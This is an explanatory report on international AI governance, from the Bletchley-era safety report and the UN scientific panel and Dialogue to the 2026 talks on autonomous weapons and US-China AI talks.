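The summits' most durable products came from the research agenda set at Bletchley. Governments at that summit backed an assessment of the science of AI safety and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, to chair it. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Its 96 experts worked with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. A second edition followed in February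 2026.

The report summarises evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well the known safeguards work. It contains no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it, but the United States reportedly declined to back the second edition.

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced models around the time of Bletchley, and Japan, Singapore and others set up their own. Leaders agreed in Seoul to link these institutes in an international network (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024)). Its members were to share findings on models' capabilities and limits, and to monitor incidents, according to India Education Diary's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network first met in San Francisco in November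 2024 and has since run joint tests, in which several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their methods.

Most of the institutes can test a model only if its developer cooperates, and they have no power to stop a release. But they give governments staff who understand the models, which few governments had in 2023. China is not a member of the network, so its testers have no regular way to compare results with the members.

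The word "safety" has largely disappeared from the names of the institutes and their network. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network dropped the word that December. A column in the Washington Examiner describes the American institute as redirected towards growth and evaluation rather than dismantled. That seems fair, since it continued testing for cyber and biological dangers under the new name.

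### How the United Nations created a panel and a dialogue

In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. The same month, states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, and committed to creating both (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*).

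Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiation over the terms. Many developing countries stressed the right of governments to shape the panel, while Western states mostly wanted independent experts chosen on merit. The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus in August 2025 as resolution 79/325. The panel's annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year to discuss safety, capacity, the compatibility of national rules and the effects of AI on society and the economy. Its remit excludes military uses. CSIS calls the resolution a "minimum common denominator" text.

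The UN's open call for panel members drew more than 2,600 candidates. After an independent review, the UN proposed 40, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The Assembly had established the panel six months earlier, when the United States let the resolution pass without asking for a vote. *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, wrongly presents the February vote as a decision on whether to establish the panel.

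A single objection would have blocked the panel at Wassenaar, but in the General Assembly the United States was outvoted and the panel started work. Its co-chairs are Bengio, who also chairs the summits' safety report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. In a preliminary report published a week before the first Dialogue, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

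### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia spoke of more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries, though the co-chairs' own summary gives the number of delegations as 163. Capelouto (2026) notes in *Token diplomacy* that the leaders of the American frontier laboratories stayed away from the week's AI meetings in the city.

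The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary, according to the UN Innovation Network. These were the divides in computing power and skills; AI's promise for development, if governments weigh it against the risks; the protection of human rights, and especially of children; and the need for international cooperation, because no government or company can govern AI alone.

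The delegations' statements show less agreement on human rights than the summary does. Three legal scholars reviewed them in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Japan or Türkiye, so the division is not simply between the West and everyone else. Leaving a subject out of a short statement isn't the same as opposing it, but a negotiated text would have forced governments to settle the point, and a chairs' summary did not.

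The scholars also found very little in the statements about where states could deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology, and the scholars think this is where the Dialogue might produce commitments.

Chatham House describes the meeting's main proposal as a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. As a first step for 2027, Costa Rica suggested that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. This is modest, but a government that receives an incident report from abroad needs to know what the sender counts as an incident. Chatham House concedes that the approach cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful to other countries.

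The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The UN Secretary-General cannot abolish it, because the General Assembly created it by resolution, but a new Secretary-General could give it less attention.

### The American objection

The United States supported some international texts on AI before it began opposing them in 2025. It endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under Biden, it led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. In September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS reports that the United States was the only country at the council meeting to push back, and that it did not attend the launch.

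The administration has several reasons, which CSIS draws from Kratsios's remarks and from the AI Action Plan of July 2025:

- International bodies tend to favour burdensome rules that would slow American companies in their race with China.
- They promote cultural agendas that the administration considers contrary to American values.
- China has growing influence over them.
- Existential risk from AI is an "ideological fixation" and does not justify global rules.

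The United States would rather set standards by selling technology, since countries that build on American chips, cloud services and models also adopt American standards. In New Delhi, Kratsios presented this as "real AI sovereignty", according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at the second Pax Silica summit and urged governments not to approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

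The point about Chinese influence is the strongest of these. CSIS, which regrets the American withdrawal, agrees that Beijing sees UN governance as a way to reduce the American lead. But by withdrawing, Washington leaves China more room for influence, and the General Assembly approved the panel anyway. The complaint about central control doesn't describe the existing bodies well, since neither the panel nor the Dialogue can order anyone to do anything. It makes more sense as a worry about where they might lead. Kratsios expressed that worry in September 2026, when he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

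American policy also affects other countries. Some governments' citizens lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and some countries' data centres need American licences. Those governments may wonder why a non-binding UN report would threaten their sovereignty more than American policy does.

The administration is sceptical of international bodies, but Helberg said in June that it was talking to allies about coordinating responses to some national security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026).

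### China's proposals and the demand for access

In July 2025, three days after the American plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that treats the United Nations as the main venue for governing AI. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chatham House mentions alongside Pax Silica as a rival grouping. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for rules made by international consensus and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS takes as a reference to American export controls.

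Chinese proposals on safety are often specific and fairly modest. The Global Times commentary, for instance, suggests that China and the United States notify each other of major AI incidents, exchange methods for evaluating advanced models and agree on watermarks for AI-generated content. None of these would restrict Chinese developers much. If rules were made by consensus, China could also refuse any that restricted them more.

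At the UN, China argues mostly for development. It has warned that AI governance must not become a game for "the club of wealthy nations", and its ambassador in Geneva devoted his remarks at the Dialogue to bridging AI divides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026)). This position serves China's interests, since its companies offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to countries that cannot afford or do not trust American ones. It is also popular because most of the world does depend on a few American and Chinese companies for AI it cannot inspect or replace.

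Developing countries want investment in data centres and skills, and a part in writing the rules. When the Dialogue was launched, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for meaningful steps to address unequal infrastructure and technical capacity. The UN has little of its own to offer. In July 2026, General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock said a proposed UN fund for AI would carry over to the session starting that September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

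After the Dialogue, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the commission is meant to expand access and build trust, and that it has no regulatory role and no members from civil society. Nvidia could help poorer countries get chips, but it cannot waive the licence that an American exporter needs to send them.

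Chatham House suggests that countries pool their computing resources to depend less on the two AI powers. Brazil's national plan, for example, supports 100 research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Pooling makes better use of the chips countries have, but they still have to buy chips from the same few suppliers under the same export rules.

### Why texts for everyone leave out chips and binding limits

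Any clause on chips would have to take a position on export controls. China and many developing countries would like it to criticise them, which the United States would not endorse, and China would refuse a clause that accepted them as legitimate security measures. A host that wants both countries to sign therefore has to leave export controls out. The governments that control the chip supply also have no reason to submit their licensing policy to a meeting of 88 or 193 states, most of which would vote for more access.

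Binding limits on advanced models are hard to agree on for a different reason. They would apply almost entirely to a few companies in the United States and China, and both governments want those companies to stay ahead. A limit would not restrict most other states now, but it might later keep their own companies from catching up. So the governments that would have to accept a limit oppose it, and the rest have more urgent demands. Baerbock told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" and urged willing countries and companies to act without waiting for it.

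The UN Dialogue covers only civilian AI, and a separate series of summits deals with military AI. Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out the flaw in this division at the opening of the Dialogue, saying that "the same models and chips have moved into the battlefield". Governments can hardly agree on limits for a dual-use technology in a forum that may not discuss military use, which is their main reason for restricting it.

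Smaller groups have gone further, but not on military AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. States that ratify it must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

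The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose obligations on every member state, and its mandate is security. On 23 September 2026 France used its turn as president to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain. France could call the briefing on its own initiative, but the United States or China could veto a binding resolution.

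## Autonomous weapons and military AI

States discuss military AI mainly in two forums. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, have talked about autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Any party can block a decision, and the United States and Russia have used this power to cut down a text that most states wanted to turn into a treaty. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. Each state chooses whether to endorse a summit's text, so no state can block it, but the United States and China have not signed the latest one.

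### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most states in Geneva describe an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has switched it on, picks and attacks its own target without further human intervention. Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that the parties still could not agree on this description after ten years of talks. Applying it to weapons that armed forces already own shows why agreement is difficult.

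The US Navy has fitted the Phalanx gun to its ships since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. A sea-skimming missile may appear on radar less than a minute before it hits, which leaves no time for an officer to approve each burst of fire. In automatic mode, Phalanx's radar finds an object, its computer works out from speed and course whether the object is a threat, and the gun fires. The crew decides only when to switch the mode on and off. By the majority's description, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, yet hardly any government wants to ban it. It fires at missiles, mostly over open water, while the crew watches. Such defences still carry some risk. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after their software mistook the aircraft for missiles.

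A small attack drone is harder to classify, because the same machine can fall on either side of the line:

- An operator steers the drone by video all the way into a truck. This is a remotely controlled weapon.
- The operator marks the truck on a screen, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone because jamming has cut the link. A person still chose the truck, so most governments would probably not call the drone autonomous.
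- The operator draws a box on a map, and the drone searches the area and attacks whatever its software recognises as a truck. Nobody chose that particular truck, and the operator may not know when or where the attack will happen.

The third drone may differ from the second only by a software update, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking at the hardware.

Some governments have proposed definitions so narrow that they cover almost nothing. In 2018 China listed five features of the weapons it considered unacceptable, including indiscriminate effects and no way to stop the weapon once it had started. No army would want such a weapon, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate ones. Russia has proposed excluding ordnance, which would arguably leave out a drone that destroys itself on its target. Palayer and Bruun report that Russia and Türkiye treat an agreed definition as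 a precondition for discussing any regulation. Under the consensus rule, either country can therefore delay the rest of the work for as long as it rejects the definition.

Most other states think a working description is enough. They prefer a two-tier structure, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on all the others, which makes the definition less important. A broad definition could then cover Phalanx without banning it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants the ban to cover unpredictable weapons and those that target people. ICRC (2026) also proposes to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, but not a house that becomes a target because soldiers are using it. Under these rules an army could send the third drone after tanks but not after infantry.

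### Does existing law suffice?

The United States, Russia and Israel are among the states that see no need for a new treaty, because international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how to fight wars, already covers autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm for the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These duties bind commanders whatever weapon they use, so a commander who releases a drone that can't tell a school bus from an army truck is already breaking the law.

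On this view, a new rule either repeats the law, and so adds nothing, or goes further and forbids lawful attacks. Germany and Britain used part of this argument in 2024, when many states and the ICRC wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of areas where civilians are present. They and Israel opposed such blanket limits, arguing that compliance with the law depends on the context. American delegations have also argued that autonomy can spare civilians, since a weapon that recognises a vehicle may do less damage than unguided shells fired at the same spot.

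Supporters of a treaty accept that the law applies, but argue that it leaves open what the person who launches the weapon has to know. Somebody must weigh the expected civilian harm of a particular attack. The operator of the third drone does so once, at launch, without knowing exactly where or when the attack will happen. That might be acceptable if the drone searches one square kilometre of open ground for ten minutes, but much less so if it searches a province for a day. No existing treaty specifies the limit.

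The Geneva talks support this reply. In 2024 Austria, Pakistan and Mexico argued that the law rules out weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace to a responsible person. The United States disagreed and warned against confusing the duty to comply with the behaviours needed for compliance. Pakistan answered that traceability does have a basis in the law, but that states had never had to think about it. It is hard to argue that the law is already clear enough if governments that all accept it disagree about whether it forbids a weapon.

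States have also written special rules for weapons that the general law already covered. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely.

The opponents have a stronger argument about weapons that target people. The law allows soldiers to shoot enemy soldiers, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target human beings would be a new restriction. Secretary-General Guterres defends the ban on moral grounds, which are a reason to change the law. A treaty with that ban would do more than clarify what states have already accepted, and a state can reasonably ask to debate it as a new restriction.

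### From the guiding principles to the 2026 elements

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 as a framework for separate protocols, and it now has five, on weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. A sixth, on autonomous weapons, would bind only the states that ratified it, so a state that wants no limits could let the others adopt it and stay out. Russia and the United States have still resisted such a protocol, perhaps because others could use it as a standard to judge their conduct even if they didn't ratify it.

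After three years of informal meetings, the parties began meeting in 2017 as a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the 2016 review conference created this group. Its first substantial result was eleven guiding principles in 2019. The members agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not binding, and the United States, Russia and China could all accept them because they mostly restate existing duties.

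At the next review conference, in December 2021, many states asked for treaty negotiations and got only a mandate for more talks. In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomacy, "instrument" can mean a treaty or a political declaration, so states that disagreed about the goal could all accept the wording.

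The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each meeting. By 2024 almost everyone, with the notable exception of Russia, agreed that the law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably anticipate or control. Palayer and Bruun thought that year's friendly tone owed much to the group not yet having to adopt a report. In September 2025 the delegations were still arguing over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but 42 states said in a joint statement that the text was good enough to start negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had taken that position, by the count of Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that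 campaigns for a treaty.

A United Nations transcript shows that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That figure is the number of parties to the convention, so it includes states that stayed silent.

American and Russian diplomats had first spent about 15 hours editing the draft in closed session, each side with about ten lawyers. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report based on three people familiar with the talks, lists what they removed:

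- the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
- a clause on taking ethical considerations into account;
- a provision that a person must check certain targets identified by AI before a strike.

The first deletion is the most revealing. In 2024, most of the group had agreed that a weapon with unforeseeable effects was already illegal. A duty to make weapons predictable follows closely from that view, though it is not quite the same. So the text everyone adopted in 2026 was probably weaker than what most of the group had accepted two years earlier.

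### The review conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued for a one-year mandate to write a protocol, since the experts had already identified its elements. By mid-week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If nearly all of them were parties to the convention, about three quarters of its members wanted a treaty.

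Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and much of the rest of the week's talks took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. The table traces his account of the mandate's wording through the week.

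| When | What the draft asked the states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
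| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty had stopped demanding that it be binding before the last exchange. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, did not name the delegations that had refused the word "negotiate".

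A United Nations mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a binding treaty, although the word sounds vaguer than "negotiate". In 2019, on a proposal by Russia, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. That mandate specified a convention, though, while the Geneva mandate specifies only "an instrument". Dropping "protocol" and "prohibitions" during the night therefore matters more than the choice of verb, because the states could have elaborated a treaty if they had kept those words.

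The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument. They are to address how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, according to Anews. An objecting state can block the draft, the recommendation, or the later adoption of a protocol. The new mandate is to produce the instrument itself, a small step beyond the old one, which was to formulate "elements of" an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed the opportunity to start negotiations at once.

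The dispute over procedure also kept the parties from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention and its existing protocols, which is the purpose of a review conference.

### Why the United States and Russia refused

Russia's public position is that humanitarian law is sufficient and that discussion must begin with a definition. In Geneva its head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. This may have been true, but it was also convenient, because the other delegations could not argue with officials who were not there.

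The United States prefers to limit itself through national policy. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive, updated in January 2023, has required commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive does not require a human to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without consulting anyone. American officials can argue that the directive is a more serious safeguard than a treaty that other parties might ignore. Critics reply that its strength depends on the current leadership.

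Russia and the United States also have military reasons to want autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones, so a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is very useful to both armies. The United States wants large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems in case of a war with China, and one operator cannot steer hundreds of them by hand. Neither Russia nor the United States would accept limits on these weapons without confidence that the other, and China, would also keep to them.

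It is less certain how much Russia and the United States each contributed in November. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that both opposed a binding agreement, but in Løvold's account of the last hours only Russia objected. One objection is enough to block consensus, so the American delegation may not have needed to say no. Nobody outside the room knows whether it would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had.

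### The votes in New York

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In its disarmament committee, 164 states voted for the first resolution in 2023 and five voted against, including Russia and India. In 2024 the vote was 161 to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. In 2025, 156 states voted in favour, and the United States voted against for the first time, alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. In October 2026, 163 states supported the resolution.

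The resolutions grew more demanding over those years. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views, and in 2024 for informal consultations in New York. The 2025 text mentioned "future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for them. Support barely fell as the requests got stronger, so the majority did not depend on the texts asking for little. Some governments in that majority would still hesitate over particular clauses. Germany and Britain, for example, can vote for negotiations and then oppose a rule against use near civilians.

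The Assembly also includes states that aren't parties to the convention. It can discuss ethics, human rights and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, while the talks in Geneva centre on humanitarian law. The Secretary-General's report of July 2024 drew on submissions from more than 73 countries. In the report, Guterres called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

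Governments in several regions have built support outside both places. Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone hosted regional conferences in 2023 and 2024, and Austria held a conference in Vienna for 144 countries. At the Sierra Leone conference, the West African states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument.

### Military AI without a veto

Many military uses of AI fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. If software recommends targets and an officer approves each one, a human has selected the target, even if the officer had only a few seconds to look. According to Fakti.bg, The Washington Post reported that the US military used Anthropic's AI in finding and striking nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its conflict with Iran. The Netherlands started the REAIM summits in 2023 to discuss military AI more broadly, including intelligence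 analysis, planning and cyber operations.

About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed the "call to action" from The Hague, a short, general text in favour of responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, 63 countries adopted a 20-point "Blueprint for Action". They agreed that humans remain responsible and accountable, that people should be appropriately involved, and that users should be able to understand and trace what an AI system produces. The United States signed the blueprint, but China, India and Israel attended without signing. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

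In A Coruña in February 2026, the number of endorsers fell to 45, and the United States joined China in not endorsing the text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a "prisoner's dilemma" among governments, similar to the one AI companies describe. BTW Media's *US and China Opt Out of Military AI Principles at Global Summit*, which quotes him, suggests that the text was harder to endorse because it was more concrete than earlier ones.

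The change of administration explains the United States' absence from the signatories better than either of these explanations, since by 2026 Washington was rejecting most international texts on AI governance. The dilemma was just as real in Seoul, where Washington signed, and a non-binding principle about human control barely constrains an army. China had already declined to sign in Seoul, so its absence was less of a change. Not counting the United States, at least 16 fewer countries signed than in Seoul, and some of those that stayed out may have seen little point in a text without Washington.

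The Netherlands and South Korea also took the content of the Seoul blueprint to the General Assembly, which adopted their resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. Russia objected that the terms were unclear, that the resolution competed with the expert group in Geneva, and that the text reflected the views of a non-inclusive group. The last objection had some merit, since Russia had not been invited to take part.

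The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the 2023 summit in The Hague. It contained ten principles and won few endorsements at first. Palayer and Bruun attribute part of the reluctance to a reference to AI in nuclear command and control, which some states read as legitimising nuclear weapons. The State Department removed the reference, dropping what was arguably the most important subject, and reissued the declaration that November. By the end of 2024 it had 58 endorsers. So a sponsor may weaken a text to get more signatures even where nobody has a veto.

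The declaration produced more practical work than most texts of its kind. The endorsers met in Washington in March 2024 and formed three working groups. The first covered testing systems and letting humans override them, the second covered training personnel, and the third covered legal review and oversight by senior officials. Their work is useful to a defence ministry buying its first AI systems. The declaration does little about the rivalry between the largest armies, because Russia and China never endorsed it.

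### Landmines and cluster munitions

Twice before, states that could not get a ban through the CCW negotiated one elsewhere. In 1996 the convention's parties tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return within about a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which they did in Ottawa in December 1997. In November 2006 a CCW review conference refused to open negotiations on a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

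The United States, Russia, China and India did not join the mine treaty or the cluster munitions treaty, but both treaties had large effects. Parties to the mine treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013, though clearance and the end of several wars also contributed, and the number has since risen. Parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions, by the end of 2023.

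Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and legal exports of them have almost stopped. The treaty can't account for all of this, since Washington suspended its own exports in 1992, before the treaty existed.

The war in Ukraine showed the limits of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both weapons extensively there. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions from 2023 and with anti-personnel mines from late 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, because they border Russia or its ally Belarus and did not want to give up a weapon that Russia keeps. Lithuania also left the treaty on cluster munitions.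 Most members far from Russia have stayed, so the treaties still hold for most of the world, but they have held least well where members felt threatened by a country that had not joined.

The absence of the major powers would probably be a bigger problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons than it was for the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Armies could give up those weapons because they had substitutes, whereas many now expect autonomy to be central to how they fight. Campaigners could also photograph mines and the people they had maimed, but outsiders often cannot establish how far a human was involved in an autonomous strike. A treaty among the states that support one would mostly bind countries that do not lead in these weapons. It could still stop their companies from exporting such weapons or parts for them, and make joint operations awkward for an ally that uses them, which is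 roughly how the mine treaty influenced the United States.

The General Assembly offers a middle course, and Stop Killer Robots named it before the conference as the alternative if the Geneva talks failed. The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exports of conventional weapons, is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a consensus conference in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3 a few days later. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. The Assembly could adopt the treaty because negotiators had finished the text before the three states blocked it. On autonomous weapons, the September report comes closest to a finished text. The United States and Russia have already removed much of what the majority would want to vote for.

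Leaving the CCW could also make it harder to agree on weaker rules that the major powers would accept, as happened with cluster munitions. In 2011 the United States, with Russian and Chinese support, proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states, mostly members of the stronger treaty negotiated outside the CCW, refused because they thought the protocol would legitimise newer ones. Because the CCW works by consensus, their refusal blocked it. If the experts propose a weak instrument in 2028, supporters of a treaty will face the same choice between accepting rules that might slightly restrain Russia and the United States and blocking them to protect a stronger text that neither will sign.

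Løvold concludes that states serious about the subject must now go elsewhere. But Canada and Norway acted after the CCW had plainly refused what they wanted, when hesitant governments could see that waiting was useless. The November mandate now gives such governments a reason to wait until 2028. Nakamitsu urged states to start work on the strongest possible instrument at once, and a government that wants to keep its allies' goodwill can do that in Geneva and put off deciding whether to go ahead without them.

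## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI since their first talks in 2024, and they have no bilateral text on it, even though no other government has to approve the wording. Each government publishes its own account of the talks, and officials add claims in interviews. The table separates what both sides reported from what only one claimed.

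| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | Claimed by one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | They exchanged views on AI's risks and governance | US: it raised Chinese misuse of AI. China: it protested against American technology restrictions |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing significant |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks on AI will resume | Trump: he and Xi discussed guardrails |
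| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI, a channel for AI incidents, and another exchange by or in November | US: the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Cooperation on AI's risks, with no shared wording | US: humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump: "joint guardrails" |

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping arranged the Geneva meeting when they met in California in November 2023. American officials said in advance that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. They wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models and Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the head of the foreign ministry's North American department, used the meeting to protest against the controls.

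According to the Chinese account, the two governments agreed that August to hold a second round at an appropriate time. They never held it. The dispute over chips made another meeting unattractive, but the timing probably mattered as much. The American election was ten weeks away, and the next administration spent much of its first year in a trade war with China.

At their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words, which makes it the firmest understanding they have reached on military AI. The commitment required little of the United States, which had already made it with Britain and France in 2022. China had not joined that statement, so the commitment was new for Beijing. Neither government explained how the other could verify its compliance.

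### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). Chip controls were absent from the summit. MLex attributes this partly to China's push to make its own chips, which left Beijing in less of a hurry to get relief from the controls.

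US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the next talks, which covered AI and trade, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, calls this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, though they had already held AI talks in Geneva. The summit seems to have added little. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, and the visit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*.

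The September statements from the White House and China's State Council, both printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Neither government promised to limit any model, chip or weapon.

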